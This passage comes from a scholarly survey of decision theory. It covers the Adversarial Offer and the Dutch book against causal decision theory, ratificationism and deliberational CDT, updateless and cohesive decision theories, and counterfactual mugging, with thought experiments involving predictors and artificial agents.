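This sum is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of ½ or more of containing the money. CDT values buying that box at no less than ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth nothing, so CDT recommends buying a box. For example, if her probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, buying box 1 is worth $0.50 and buying box 2 is worth $1.10.

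But whichever box she buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted her choice and left that box empty. Her expected loss is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, which is the seller's expected gain. Someone following EDT uses this figure and declines to buy.

The two figures differ because CDT treats the buyer's choice as independent of the seller's prediction. It uses the same three probabilities to evaluate every option, even though buying box 1 would be strong evidence that the seller had predicted it. Once the buyer has paid, she takes that evidence into account and agrees with the seller that her box is worth only 75 cents, and she could have foreseen this change before she paid.

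Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually end up poorer than one-boxers, but they wouldn't pay more to play than they expect to win. Here the causal decision theorist loses money, on average, by dealing with the seller.

### Paying to avoid the offer

One purchase in four still brings a profit of $2, and the two theories calculate expected loss differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the offer so that the buyer is certain to lose money.

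Oesterheld and Conitzer give the buyer an extra choice before the sale. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she can pay him $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale. He doesn't predict whether she will, and she can't bind herself on Monday to a course of action on Tuesday. If the extra choice came after the sale, with the seller charging a small fee to take a box back, a buyer who knew about the fee would foresee returning the box and wouldn't buy it.

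The buyer knows she will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, though she may not know which one. Whichever box she buys will probably be empty, so she expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead. She therefore pays the $0.20 to prevent it. If she had refused to pay on Monday and declined both boxes on Tuesday, she would have lost nothing.

Only Tuesday's purchase depends on treating the choice as independent of the prediction. On Monday, she treats that purchase like any other future event and forecasts how likely a box is to be empty given that she buys it, as EDT would. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday, knowing she would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay the 20 cents. The certain loss also requires an accurate forecast. A causal decision theorist who wrongly expected to decline on Tuesday would keep her 20 cents on Monday and then lose 25 cents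 on average.

Abram Demski had earlier constructed a Dutch book from Death in Damascus, in the forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT*. When the man chooses a city, he may also take a side bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he survives. If he thinks he has an even chance of surviving, CDT values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1, or half a unit. Once he has chosen, he expects Death to be in that city, so he accepts when someone offers him half a unit for a promise to pay 3 units if he survives. The two payments of 3 units cancel out, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies. Even if he foresees all this, the first bet still seems worth taking, because the second offer will come either way.

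Demski concluded that CDT's expectations should always match EDT's. A commenter objected that the method works in Death in Damascus but not in general, because adding a bet can change which act is best and therefore what performing an act would indicate. Demski responded by making the bets much smaller, but these exploit an agent only if there is some chance it will perform the act in question.

### How well the seller has to predict

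Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five ways a causal decision theorist could respond. She could say that nobody could make such an offer, that the offer has no bearing on decision theory, that CDT's advice about it is acceptable, or that a modified version of CDT avoids the loss. Or she could give up two-boxing and the reasoning behind it.

The seller can profit even if he predicts only slightly better than chance. With a $3 prize, he must be right more than two thirds of the time, but a smaller prize lowers that threshold. Suppose he is right about the buyer's purchases with probability ½ + ε. CDT recommends buying a box if the prize is above $2, and he profits on average if it is below $2 ÷ (1 − 2ε). If he is right 55 per cent of the time, he can therefore use any prize between $2 and about $2.22. At $2.10, CDT assigns at least one box an expected gain of 5 cents or more, while the buyer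 loses 5.5 cents on average.

To be safe from every such seller, she would have to be completely unpredictable, and most people aren't. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players. They add that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. It would be odd to say that such a program could never follow CDT.

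Neal raises the possibility that nobody could make the Adversarial Offer by ordinary means. He argues that a causal decision theorist's wavering in Newcomb Insurance is in effect random, so forbidding her to randomise there amounts to forbidding her to use CDT. He leaves open whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer, where it would have to be stronger. The predictor in Newcomb Insurance must be right more than 75 per cent of the time, whereas a seller who can set the prize needs only a slight pattern in how people's wavering ends.

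Someone could grant that the offer is possible but object that judging CDT by it is like judging a car by how well it drives under water. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits. They also want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, including artificial ones that run on a computer program. Few people will ever face Newcomb's problem, but anyone who can predict causal decision theorists has a financial reason to make them this offer.

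### Tossing a coin

If the buyer had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, she could let it choose the box. Her chance of finding the money would then be at least one half, and she would gain 50 cents or more on average.

An orthodox causal decision theorist, however, never strictly prefers to toss the coin. Tossing it is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't be higher than the value of the better box. She is willing to toss only when she is indifferent between the boxes, and even then she may break the tie predictably, for example by always taking the first box. An extra cent in one of the boxes might end her indifference.

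Ahmed relies on the same feature of CDT in Dicing with Death, where a merchant offers to sell the man in Damascus a coin toss that will decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will buy it but not how the coin will land. In Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, survival is worth 10 units and the merchant charges a small fee, f. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while the coin toss is worth 5 − f. CDT therefore never recommends buying the coin toss, although people who buy it survive half the time and people who pick a city themselves almost always die.

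Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death predicts so well, and that the intuition in favour of the coin weakens once we have an explanation. Solomon argues that an undecided man has no reason to want the coin. If Death is waiting in the city he would have picked, the coin lowers his chance of dying from 1 to 1/2, but if Death is in the other city, it raises the chance from 0 to 1/2. These possibilities are equally likely only if he doesn't treat his choice of city as evidence about where Death will be, and CDT's critics think he should treat it as evidence.

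The seller could also leave both boxes empty if he predicts that the buyer will randomise, but a causal decision theorist who suspects this may decline to buy and so avoid the loss. The seller does better if he can see her toss the coin and then remove the money. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so she won't toss it if she follows CDT, and the original argument for buying one of the boxes applies again. He could also increase the prize as she becomes more confident that both boxes are empty, so that a purchase always looks worthwhile to her.

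A coin therefore protects her only if the seller can't foresee how it will land and can't detect or punish its use. She also needs a version of CDT that tells her to use it.

### Acts that still look best once chosen

*Ratificationism* can supply that instruction. It permits only acts that CDT would still rank highest if the agent knew she was going to perform them. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes this test.

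To apply it to the Adversarial Offer, suppose that when the seller is wrong, he is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two acts. The buyer's valuations then depend on what she expects to do:

| What she expects to do | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |
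| Buy either, with equal probability | $0.69 | $0.69 | $0 |

None of the three definite acts passes. Even declining fails, because if she is going to decline, the seller has probably foreseen it and filled both boxes. Picking a box at random, with equal chances, passes provided the seller can't foresee which one she will pick. But if he leaves both boxes empty whenever he predicts she will randomise, declining looks better than randomising, so no option passes.

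Causal decision theorists who want to rule out unstable choices also have to reject a principle that orthodox CDT satisfies, if Gallow is right in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. The principle is for comparing two acts that don't influence whether some fact holds. If the acts are equally rational supposing that the fact doesn't hold, the comparison should depend only on which is more rational supposing that it does. Gallow argues that this principle leads to unstable choices.

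### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Deliberational CDT treats the buyer's changing expectations about her own act as information she should use. Solomon describes a loop in which the buyer calculates the value of each act from her current beliefs, becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform the best one, and revises her beliefs about the prediction to match. She stops when another round would change nothing. In Death in Damascus, the man ends up giving each city a probability of one half, and each is then worth 50.

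Suppose the buyer begins with a probability of 0.6 that she will buy box 1, 0.3 that she will buy box 2 and 0.1 that she will decline. Under the same assumption about the seller's errors, her probabilities that he predicted these acts are 0.5, about 0.31 and about 0.19. Box 1 is worth $0.50 and box 2 about $1.06, so she leans towards box 2. Doing so makes box 2 less attractive and box 1 more attractive. Declining is never the best option, and its probability falls to zero. She ends up equally inclined to buy either box, with each worth about $0.69.

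She does gain 69 cents on average if her indecision ends in a way the seller can't foresee. But he is then right about her final purchase only 44 per cent of the time, so she isn't facing the offer that Oesterheld and Conitzer described. If he is right 75 per cent of the time, she loses 25 cents on average, however carefully she deliberated.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends this version of CDT. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is the right choice, and he objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the purchase using the buyer's beliefs before she deliberated. He thinks she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee what she will end up doing, she expects a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. She also does better than a follower of EDT, who declines and gains nothing.

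Schwarz concedes that the problem has no stable solution if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. Remaining undecided is then worth −$0.25, and buying either box outright looks better. He finds it intuitive that she should decline in this case, but he can also understand the view that no act is permitted or forbidden. On that view, someone who expects to buy a box should pay the 20 cents on Monday, and Schwarz is "not sure how bad that would be". CDT would neither have recommended nor ruled out the purchase that makes paying worthwhile, so it gives a predictable buyer no advice about whether to make it.

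### More cautious versions of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might use several sets of probabilities at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty. If she judges each act by the set that makes it look worst, she will decline. She will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. They also consider having her follow the policy on Tuesday that she would have committed to on Monday. This saves her the 20 cents but doesn't change what she does with the original offer, which involves only one choice.

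Solomon considers how a risk-averse form of CDT would handle a case that Spencer and Wells call the Frustrater. An envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected the chooser to take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The values CDT assigns to the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth more than the envelope, even though anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. Deliberation doesn't help, because it reduces the probability of taking the envelope to zero.

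Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, in which an agent can give less weight to the better outcomes, for instance by squaring their probabilities. If the agent follows this rule and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent ends deliberation about 85 per cent likely to take the envelope. Solomon infers that people prefer the envelope because they dislike risk, and that the case presents no new problem for CDT, but takes no position on whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. Causal decision theorists can adopt the risk-averse form of their theory if it is, or dismiss the preference for the envelope as a mistake if it isn't.

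The same rule gives much less protection against the Adversarial Offer. Under it, buying a box that contains money with probability P is worth −$1 + $3 × P². With the seller's accuracy and errors as above, deliberation ends when P is about 0.58, and the buyer then has about a 5 per cent chance of declining. If she cubes the probability instead of squaring it, she declines only about 42 per cent of the time.

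### Accepting the loss

A causal decision theorist might keep her theory and deny that losing money in this way matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, and that it would be odd to accept them for that purpose but reject them here. They agree that the change of verdict in Newcomb's problem is defensible, because the chooser loses her influence over the opaque box between the two verdicts. In their own case, the seller made his prediction on Sunday, so the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, and the only change is that the purchase has become her present choice.

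Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, accepts that a rational agent can be exploited over time. In his variation on Newcomb Insurance, a causal decision theorist may take two boxes and then bet that the predictor was right. She is then certain to lose $15, although another pair of acts would have guaranteed her a gain of $25. Spencer considers neither choice irrational. Like Schwarz, he compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since they disagree about what the opaque box contains.

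This defence doesn't work in a case he calls Two Rooms. A chooser receives $35 if she enters room 1 and faces the Frustrater if she enters room 2. A causal decision theorist expects that in room 2 she would take a box and probably get nothing, so she enters room 1. She could have had $40 for certain by entering room 2 and taking the envelope. Her two selves agree in this case. If she thinks each box is equally likely to contain the $100, both value entering room 2 and taking a box at $50, which is more than room 1 pays.

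Spencer bases his argument on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. Suppose an agent knows of an option in one decision that would bring her a given sum, while every option in another decision would bring her less. He argues that a rational agent always prefers to face the first decision, because she can trust herself to choose well. The opt-out violates this principle too, because the buyer pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid a choice on Tuesday in which she could be sure of losing nothing by declining.

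Spencer thinks it is sensible to avoid room 2 if you know you would choose a box there, and that the mistake is being disposed to choose one. By the same reasoning, the buyer's mistake is Tuesday's purchase, and Monday's payment is a reasonable precaution against it.

Solomon replies that a risk-averse causal decision theorist would expect to take the envelope and could therefore enter room 2. But he concedes that causal decision theorists who consider risk aversion irrational can't use this reply, and that risk aversion doesn't obviously explain why entering room 1 seems wrong.

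### Whether the seller's knowledge explains the loss

The seller knows what he put in the boxes, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that he can make money from the buyer without knowing this. An independent predictor could fill the boxes and give them to him sealed. He would then know no more about their contents than the buyer does, and she would still lose 25 cents on average. This matters because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality.

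The causal decision theorist knows the rules and how accurate the predictions are, and on Monday she correctly works out that whichever box she buys will probably be empty. On Tuesday she sets this aside when she compares the boxes, because buying a box wouldn't cause it to be empty.

The causal decision theorist can point out that followers of EDT also miss an opportunity. When one of them declines to buy, the seller has probably predicted this and put $3 in both boxes, so buying either would have made a $2 profit. This is true, and it is the two-boxer's usual complaint about one-boxers. But in Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can add that the predictor gave her worse options than it gave the one-boxers, and that she made the best of them. The causal decision theorist can't say that here, because she could have declined at no cost, and at least one of the boxes always contains $3. She loses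 money because she usually buys the empty one.

The loss therefore counts against orthodox CDT when a predictable buyer acts on it, and isn't merely the result of facing a better-informed opponent. It doesn't show that her beliefs contradict each other, since she can consistently expect to lose by a purchase that she also thinks would cause her to gain. The problem is that on Monday she pays 20 cents because she expects to lose by buying, but on Tuesday she would have bought because she thinks buying would cause her to gain.

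## Choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint

Under several decision theories, an agent should do whatever she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to do. A similar rule would save Eve in Satan's Apple. These theories change the usual calculation in two ways. The agent evaluates a policy, which assigns an act to each observation she might make, instead of a single act. She also evaluates it with the beliefs she had, or should have had, before she observed anything.

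McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the general formula. Let f be a policy, E a complete course of events, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) the probability that E happens if the agent follows f. Then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total without looking at any observation. When she later observes X, she performs f*(X), the act that f* assigns to X.

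In most decisions, this gives the same advice as updating on X and then choosing the best act. Suppose her policy has no bearing on what she will observe, and the outcome after each observation depends only on what she does there. The formula then splits into one part for each observation:

EU(f) = Σ P(X) × EU(f(X) given X)

The act for X appears only in the part for X, so she maximises the total by choosing, for each observation, the act that is best given that observation. Someone who looks at the sky and decides whether to carry an umbrella gets the same answer from both methods. The two methods can give different answers if what she would do on seeing X affects whether she sees X, or what she receives when she sees something else.

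### Newcomb's problem with the contents in view

Gibbard and Harper considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state its rule carefully. The predictor puts the million in its box if it predicts that the chooser, on seeing the million there, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time about what she would do on seeing the million. She has four policies:

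| Policy | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take one only if the million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both only if the million is there | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the million is there and take it otherwise. This earns an average of only $10 more per game than always taking one box, because the extra $1,000 comes in just one game out of a hundred.

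Once the chooser sees the million, however, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so EDT now agrees with CDT. EDT favoured one box in the original problem because that choice was evidence that the million was there. Now that she can see the million, the probability that it is there is 1 whichever act she conditions on. If she sees an empty box instead, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing. A follower of EDT therefore takes both boxes whatever she sees, and can expect $11,000. Before the prediction, she would have paid up to $979,010 to be bound to the best policy. The reversal between planning and acting is thus not limited to CDT and other independence-based procedures.

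In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks taking both boxes is the rational choice in Newcomb's Problem because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He accepts that nearly all who take one box leave with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

### Why one change is not enough

MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must change both what she evaluates and the beliefs she uses. Suppose she compares the four policies but relies on her current knowledge that the million is in the box. The two policies that take one box when the million is there give her $1,000,000, and the two that take both give her $1,001,000. What a policy assigns to an empty box makes no difference, because she knows the box isn't empty. She therefore takes both boxes, as she would if she compared single acts.

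If she sets aside what she has seen but still compares single acts, she is back in the original problem with the opaque box. Under CDT she takes both boxes. Under EDT she takes one, even when she can see that the million is missing, so she sometimes needlessly gets nothing. An agent who sets aside her observations can respond to them only through a policy.

### What the predictor predicts

In some versions of the story, the only rule is that the predictor fills the box if it expects the chooser to take one box. This works when the box is opaque, but if she can see inside, she can react to the forecast. Suppose she would take both boxes if she saw the million and one box if she didn't. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it supplies the million, and she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the million out, and she takes one. No forecast about her can come true, so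 it is inconsistent to stipulate that forecasts about her are 99 per cent accurate. MacDermott and colleagues point out that her policy would falsify even a purely statistical claim about how often forecasts and choices match, so the problem doesn't come from causation.

The reverse policy, taking one box only if the million is there, has a milder defect. Either forecast about someone who follows it would come true, so the predictor is free to make either one. Meacham assumes that a predictor with this freedom is stingy and leaves the million out. The policy, which came first in the table, then earns only $1,000, and always taking one box does far better. He excludes from the game anyone who would defy every forecast.

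The rule that MacDermott and colleagues use avoids both difficulties. The predictor forecasts only how the chooser would respond to seeing the million. This forecast depends on her policy, not on her eventual act, so there is no circular dependence between the forecast and the act. The rule therefore works even for a defiant chooser. The predictor foresees that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the million out. She then takes one box, and the forecast is still correct.

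This solution requires more of the predictor than the original problem did. If someone would take both boxes on seeing the million, the forecast about her usually concerns a situation she never faces, so a record of past games can't directly confirm it. The story stipulates that the predictor is accurate about choices people would have made, so a two-boxer can't reply here, as one could to Hoefer and colleagues, that the predictor's accuracy covers only the choices people actually make.

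### Rules that recommend themselves

In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked when a decision rule would recommend itself. Choosing which rule to follow is itself a decision, so one can apply a rule to that choice and see whether it picks itself or a rival. Meacham makes the question precise by defining self-recommendation relative to a set of beliefs and desires. A rule is self-recommending from that perspective if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks highest, given those beliefs and desires.

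No sensible rule would pass from every perspective. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads but knows she will forget this before she can bet on it. EDT may then rank always betting on heads above following EDT, but only because she will later have worse information. People who expect their values to change, or expect to fail to follow the rule, can have similar reasons to prefer a different strategy. Meacham therefore considers only agents who will update in the standard way, keep the same desires and almost certainly stick to the rule.

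EDT and CDT sometimes fail even for these agents. In the version with visible boxes, before the prediction, EDT ranks leaving the $1,000 when the million is visible far above what its followers will do. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks taking only the first 100 pieces above taking them all, which its followers do.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what CDT would recommend in place of itself. They imagine an artificial agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If the agent waits until after the copying, CDT recommends against the change, because it would no longer affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at any time t, CDT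 recommends switching to a rule that always does what would have looked best by causal standards at t. That rule does well when the copying or predicting happens after t, but no better than CDT when it happened earlier.

If an agent ranks whole strategies from an initial standpoint and then follows the best one, she will approve of this rule from that standpoint almost by construction. This makes the rule stable, but it is an open question why the initial standpoint should govern a choice she makes later, when she knows more.

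### Three ways to fix the earlier standpoint

In Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* (1990), the earlier standpoint is one the agent actually occupied. A resolute agent carries out a plan because she settled on it earlier, even where she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. If she adopted the best policy for the visible boxes before the predictor examined her, she now leaves the $1,000. But as Meacham observes, this kind of rule needs an earlier plan or commitment. Someone who first hears of the game when she is already looking at the million has no such plan to carry out.

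The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* defends a similar idea. It treats such choices as cooperation with one's past self, and suggests that people will find them less absurd if they see that cooperation as a reason from outside decision theory.

Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, doesn't require the agent to have planned anything. She evaluates strategies that cover every decision problem she could face, where a decision problem consists of her beliefs, her desires and her options at the time. The value of a strategy S is

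CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for her initial credences, and iu for her initial utilities. The colon leaves open how she supposes that she follows S. If she conditions on following it, the result is an evidential version of the theory. If she asks what following it would cause, the result is a causal version.

"Initial credences" could mean the first beliefs the agent ever had, but Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to give those special authority. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence whatsoever. Since she may not know what these are, he gives a second formula, which averages over the candidates and uses her present utilities, u:

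CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) × u(wⱼ)

Here cr(icᵢ) is her present credence that icᵢ is the correct set of initial credences.

Wei Dai set out the first form of *updateless decision theory* in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as a single input and must return an output. The program starts with probabilities for the ways the world might run and preferences about them, and it never revises the probabilities. For each possible output, it works out how the world would go if it returned that output for the input it has received. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister's formula describes a later form, which chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. In both forms, the earlier standpoint is the set of probabilities the program began with.

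Dai's theory also treats whatever follows logically from the program's output as depending on the choice, including what any equivalent program elsewhere would return. Functional decision theory develops this idea further. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes updateless decision theory as an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but adds that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Resolute choice requires less foresight, since the agent needs to have considered only the situations her plan covers.

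### Counterfactual mugging

The three theories do not all recommend the same choice in a case that Vladimir Nesov described in another 2009 forum post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor known to be honest and reliable, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. She had never heard of the game, and she will never meet Omega again.

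From a standpoint before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs her $100 and brings her no benefit. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT both refuse at this point, although each would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

This case is a harder test than the visible boxes, where someone who leaves the $1,000 still gets a million. Someone who pays Omega ends up poorer, and the policy of paying benefits her only in a course of events that she knows didn't happen. Resolute choice doesn't require her to pay, because she never made a plan. Cohesive and updateless decision theory do require it, as long as her initial probabilities are suitable.

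Whether paying is the better policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs about whom she might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent was initially certain she would meet one of the two, with probability p that it would be No-mega. The policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Once she meets Omega, she knows she hasn't met No-mega, but if she evaluates policies with her initial beliefs, she must still take No-mega into account.

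Another commenter replied that an opposite being, which rewards people who would pay, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. This may be right, but it shows how much the choice of policy depends on the initial probabilities of very strange events. Ur-priors offer little help, since nobody can use their experience to find out what they would believe without experience.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure without a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. She then loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob assigns to her card being high. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero, so it seems obvious that she should. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high. She then loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high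 ones, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always one half, and she loses 25 cents every time.

The better policy requires Alice to hide a low card, which costs her 25 cents, because of what would have happened if the card had been high. In repeated play, she would recover the 25 cents through Bob's later guesses, so hiding the card could be rational under any theory. In a single game, she can recover it only if Bob already understands how she decides. Omega's power of prediction provides that understanding in Nesov's case.

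### Whether she ignores what she knows

The agent who pays Omega knows that the coin landed tails, and it seems perverse for her to rank her options as though she didn't. Meacham answers that her information still affects what she does, because the act her strategy assigns depends partly on her current beliefs, so different evidence can lead to different acts. Dai makes a similar point about an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. Under the policy with the best average score, the program states the proportion of red balls among those left, exactly as it would if it updated its beliefs.

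Meacham also asks critics to explain why an agent should do what is reasonable by her current beliefs instead of her initial ones. He says that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the critics are assuming their conclusion, and if it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already being reasonable. He thinks we should judge cohesive decision theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct.

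The urn shows that these theories can learn from evidence, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the coin. In the coin case, the possibility of heads keeps its full weight in the ranking even after the agent has ruled it out. Meacham's challenge also applies in the other direction, since anyone who says the agent should pay because paying was the better policy before the toss assumes that the earlier ranking still has authority.

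An agent can keep the earlier ranking without contradiction. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learning program that does this. When an observation rules out some course of events, ordinary updating discards whatever the agent would have gained there, but their rule adds the expected value of the excluded events to a running total, so that the later comparison between policies matches the earlier one. In counterfactual mugging, such a rule would credit the policy of paying with $5,000 from heads and subtract $50 for tails, which gives the original $4,950. The calculation is consistent, but it assumes that the agent should still care about money she would have received if the coin had landed heads, which her critics deny.

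The earlier standpoint is least attractive when the agent may already have departed from the best plan. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she preregistered last year, she gets a $100 discount. The best plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. She can't remember whether she preregistered, and gives it a probability of p. Signing up is now worth

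p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50

so she should sign only if p is at least one half. But if she simply carries out her part of the best plan, she will sign even when she is almost sure that she never preregistered and will lose $50.

Barnett, who defends a policy-based form of CDT, avoids this result by restricting what a policy covers. In the gym case, the agent's policy settles only whether she signs now and leaves her uncertainty about last year unchanged. He argues that if she is uncertain about her past act, it can't be part of the policy she now controls. Meacham's strategies cover a whole life, and he accepts that this can lead to strange advice. On his theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar should go there and not drink, even if she believes she will probably start drinking once inside.

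### A standpoint that comes after the prediction

An earlier standpoint doesn't help a causal decision theorist if the predictor had already acted by then. Suppose she chooses a policy for the visible boxes after the predictor has finished but before she looks. Let q be her probability that the million is there. By causal standards, her policies are now worth:

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
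| Always take one box | q × $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Take one only if the million is there | q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 |
| Take both only if the million is there | q × $1,000,000 + q × $1,000 |

Always taking both boxes is the best policy for every q between 0 and 1. Although she is evaluating policies and hasn't updated on what is in the boxes, she still takes both, because no policy she can adopt now would affect the contents.

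MacDermott and colleagues list updateless CDT as taking one box in both the original problem and the visible version. They get this result because, in their causal model, the prediction depends on the chooser's decision rule, and she evaluates a policy by supposing an intervention on that rule. The program that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem works similarly. It chooses a probability r of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that probability and forecasts one-boxing with probability r × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). With $10 in the opaque box if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and $1 in the transparent box, the program takes one box when α is above 0.55, the same threshold as EDT for prizes in that ratio. A causal decision theorist could accept this calculation for an agent who adopts a policy before the predictor reads it, but would deny that it describes someone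 who starts deliberating when the boxes are ready.

Going back to an agent's earlier beliefs doesn't give her influence over the prediction. Barnett credits the philosopher Preston Greene with the point that one-boxers reason from an earlier time, not from an earlier state of evidence. Cohesive decision theory uses the agent's ur-priors, which contain no evidence about any prediction. But if the predictor acted before she was born, following a strategy still wouldn't cause it to fill the box. The causal version of the theory therefore tells her to take both boxes, while the evidential version can tell her to take one.

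Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to make a similar objection to updateless CDT. A researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would always refuse to pay.

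The agent can't change the code the researcher is studying by rewriting itself now. With a probability p of blackmail, it expects to lose $150 million × p if it rewrites itself and $100 million × p if it doesn't and later pays, so by causal standards it should not rewrite itself. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an updateless form of CDT still pays, and that the agent needs to consider logical connections as well as causal ones.

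Barnett replies that they have put the policy at the wrong time. The original code causes both the researcher's prediction and the agent's action. If the agent's policy is that code, choosing a policy influences both, and a causal theory can recommend refusing. He proposes that the policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding. He notes that without some such limit, a determinist might have to identify the policy with the initial state of the universe.

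Barnett and a conventional causal decision theorist can agree about every causal link in this case and still disagree about whether an agent deciding today may treat code written long ago as part of what it is now choosing. A two-boxer will say that it may not, for the same reason that she can't choose what the predictor saw when it examined her. Even Barnett's version of CDT takes both boxes if the predictor based its forecast on something that existed before the code, such as the habits of the programmer who later wrote it, because the policy then comes too late to influence the forecast.

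## Choosing a disposition or a decision procedure

Barnett's agent chooses code that existed before anyone predicted what she would do. Others have reached a similar position by considering what kind of chooser it is best to be. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. He then counted an act as rational if it followed from a rational disposition.

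Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates the proposal as a rule about plans. An agent should do A at time t₁ if, at some earlier time t₀, following a plan that includes doing A at t₁ maximises expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should then take one box if t₀ is before the prediction and both boxes if t₀ is after it, but the rule doesn't specify which t₀ to use.

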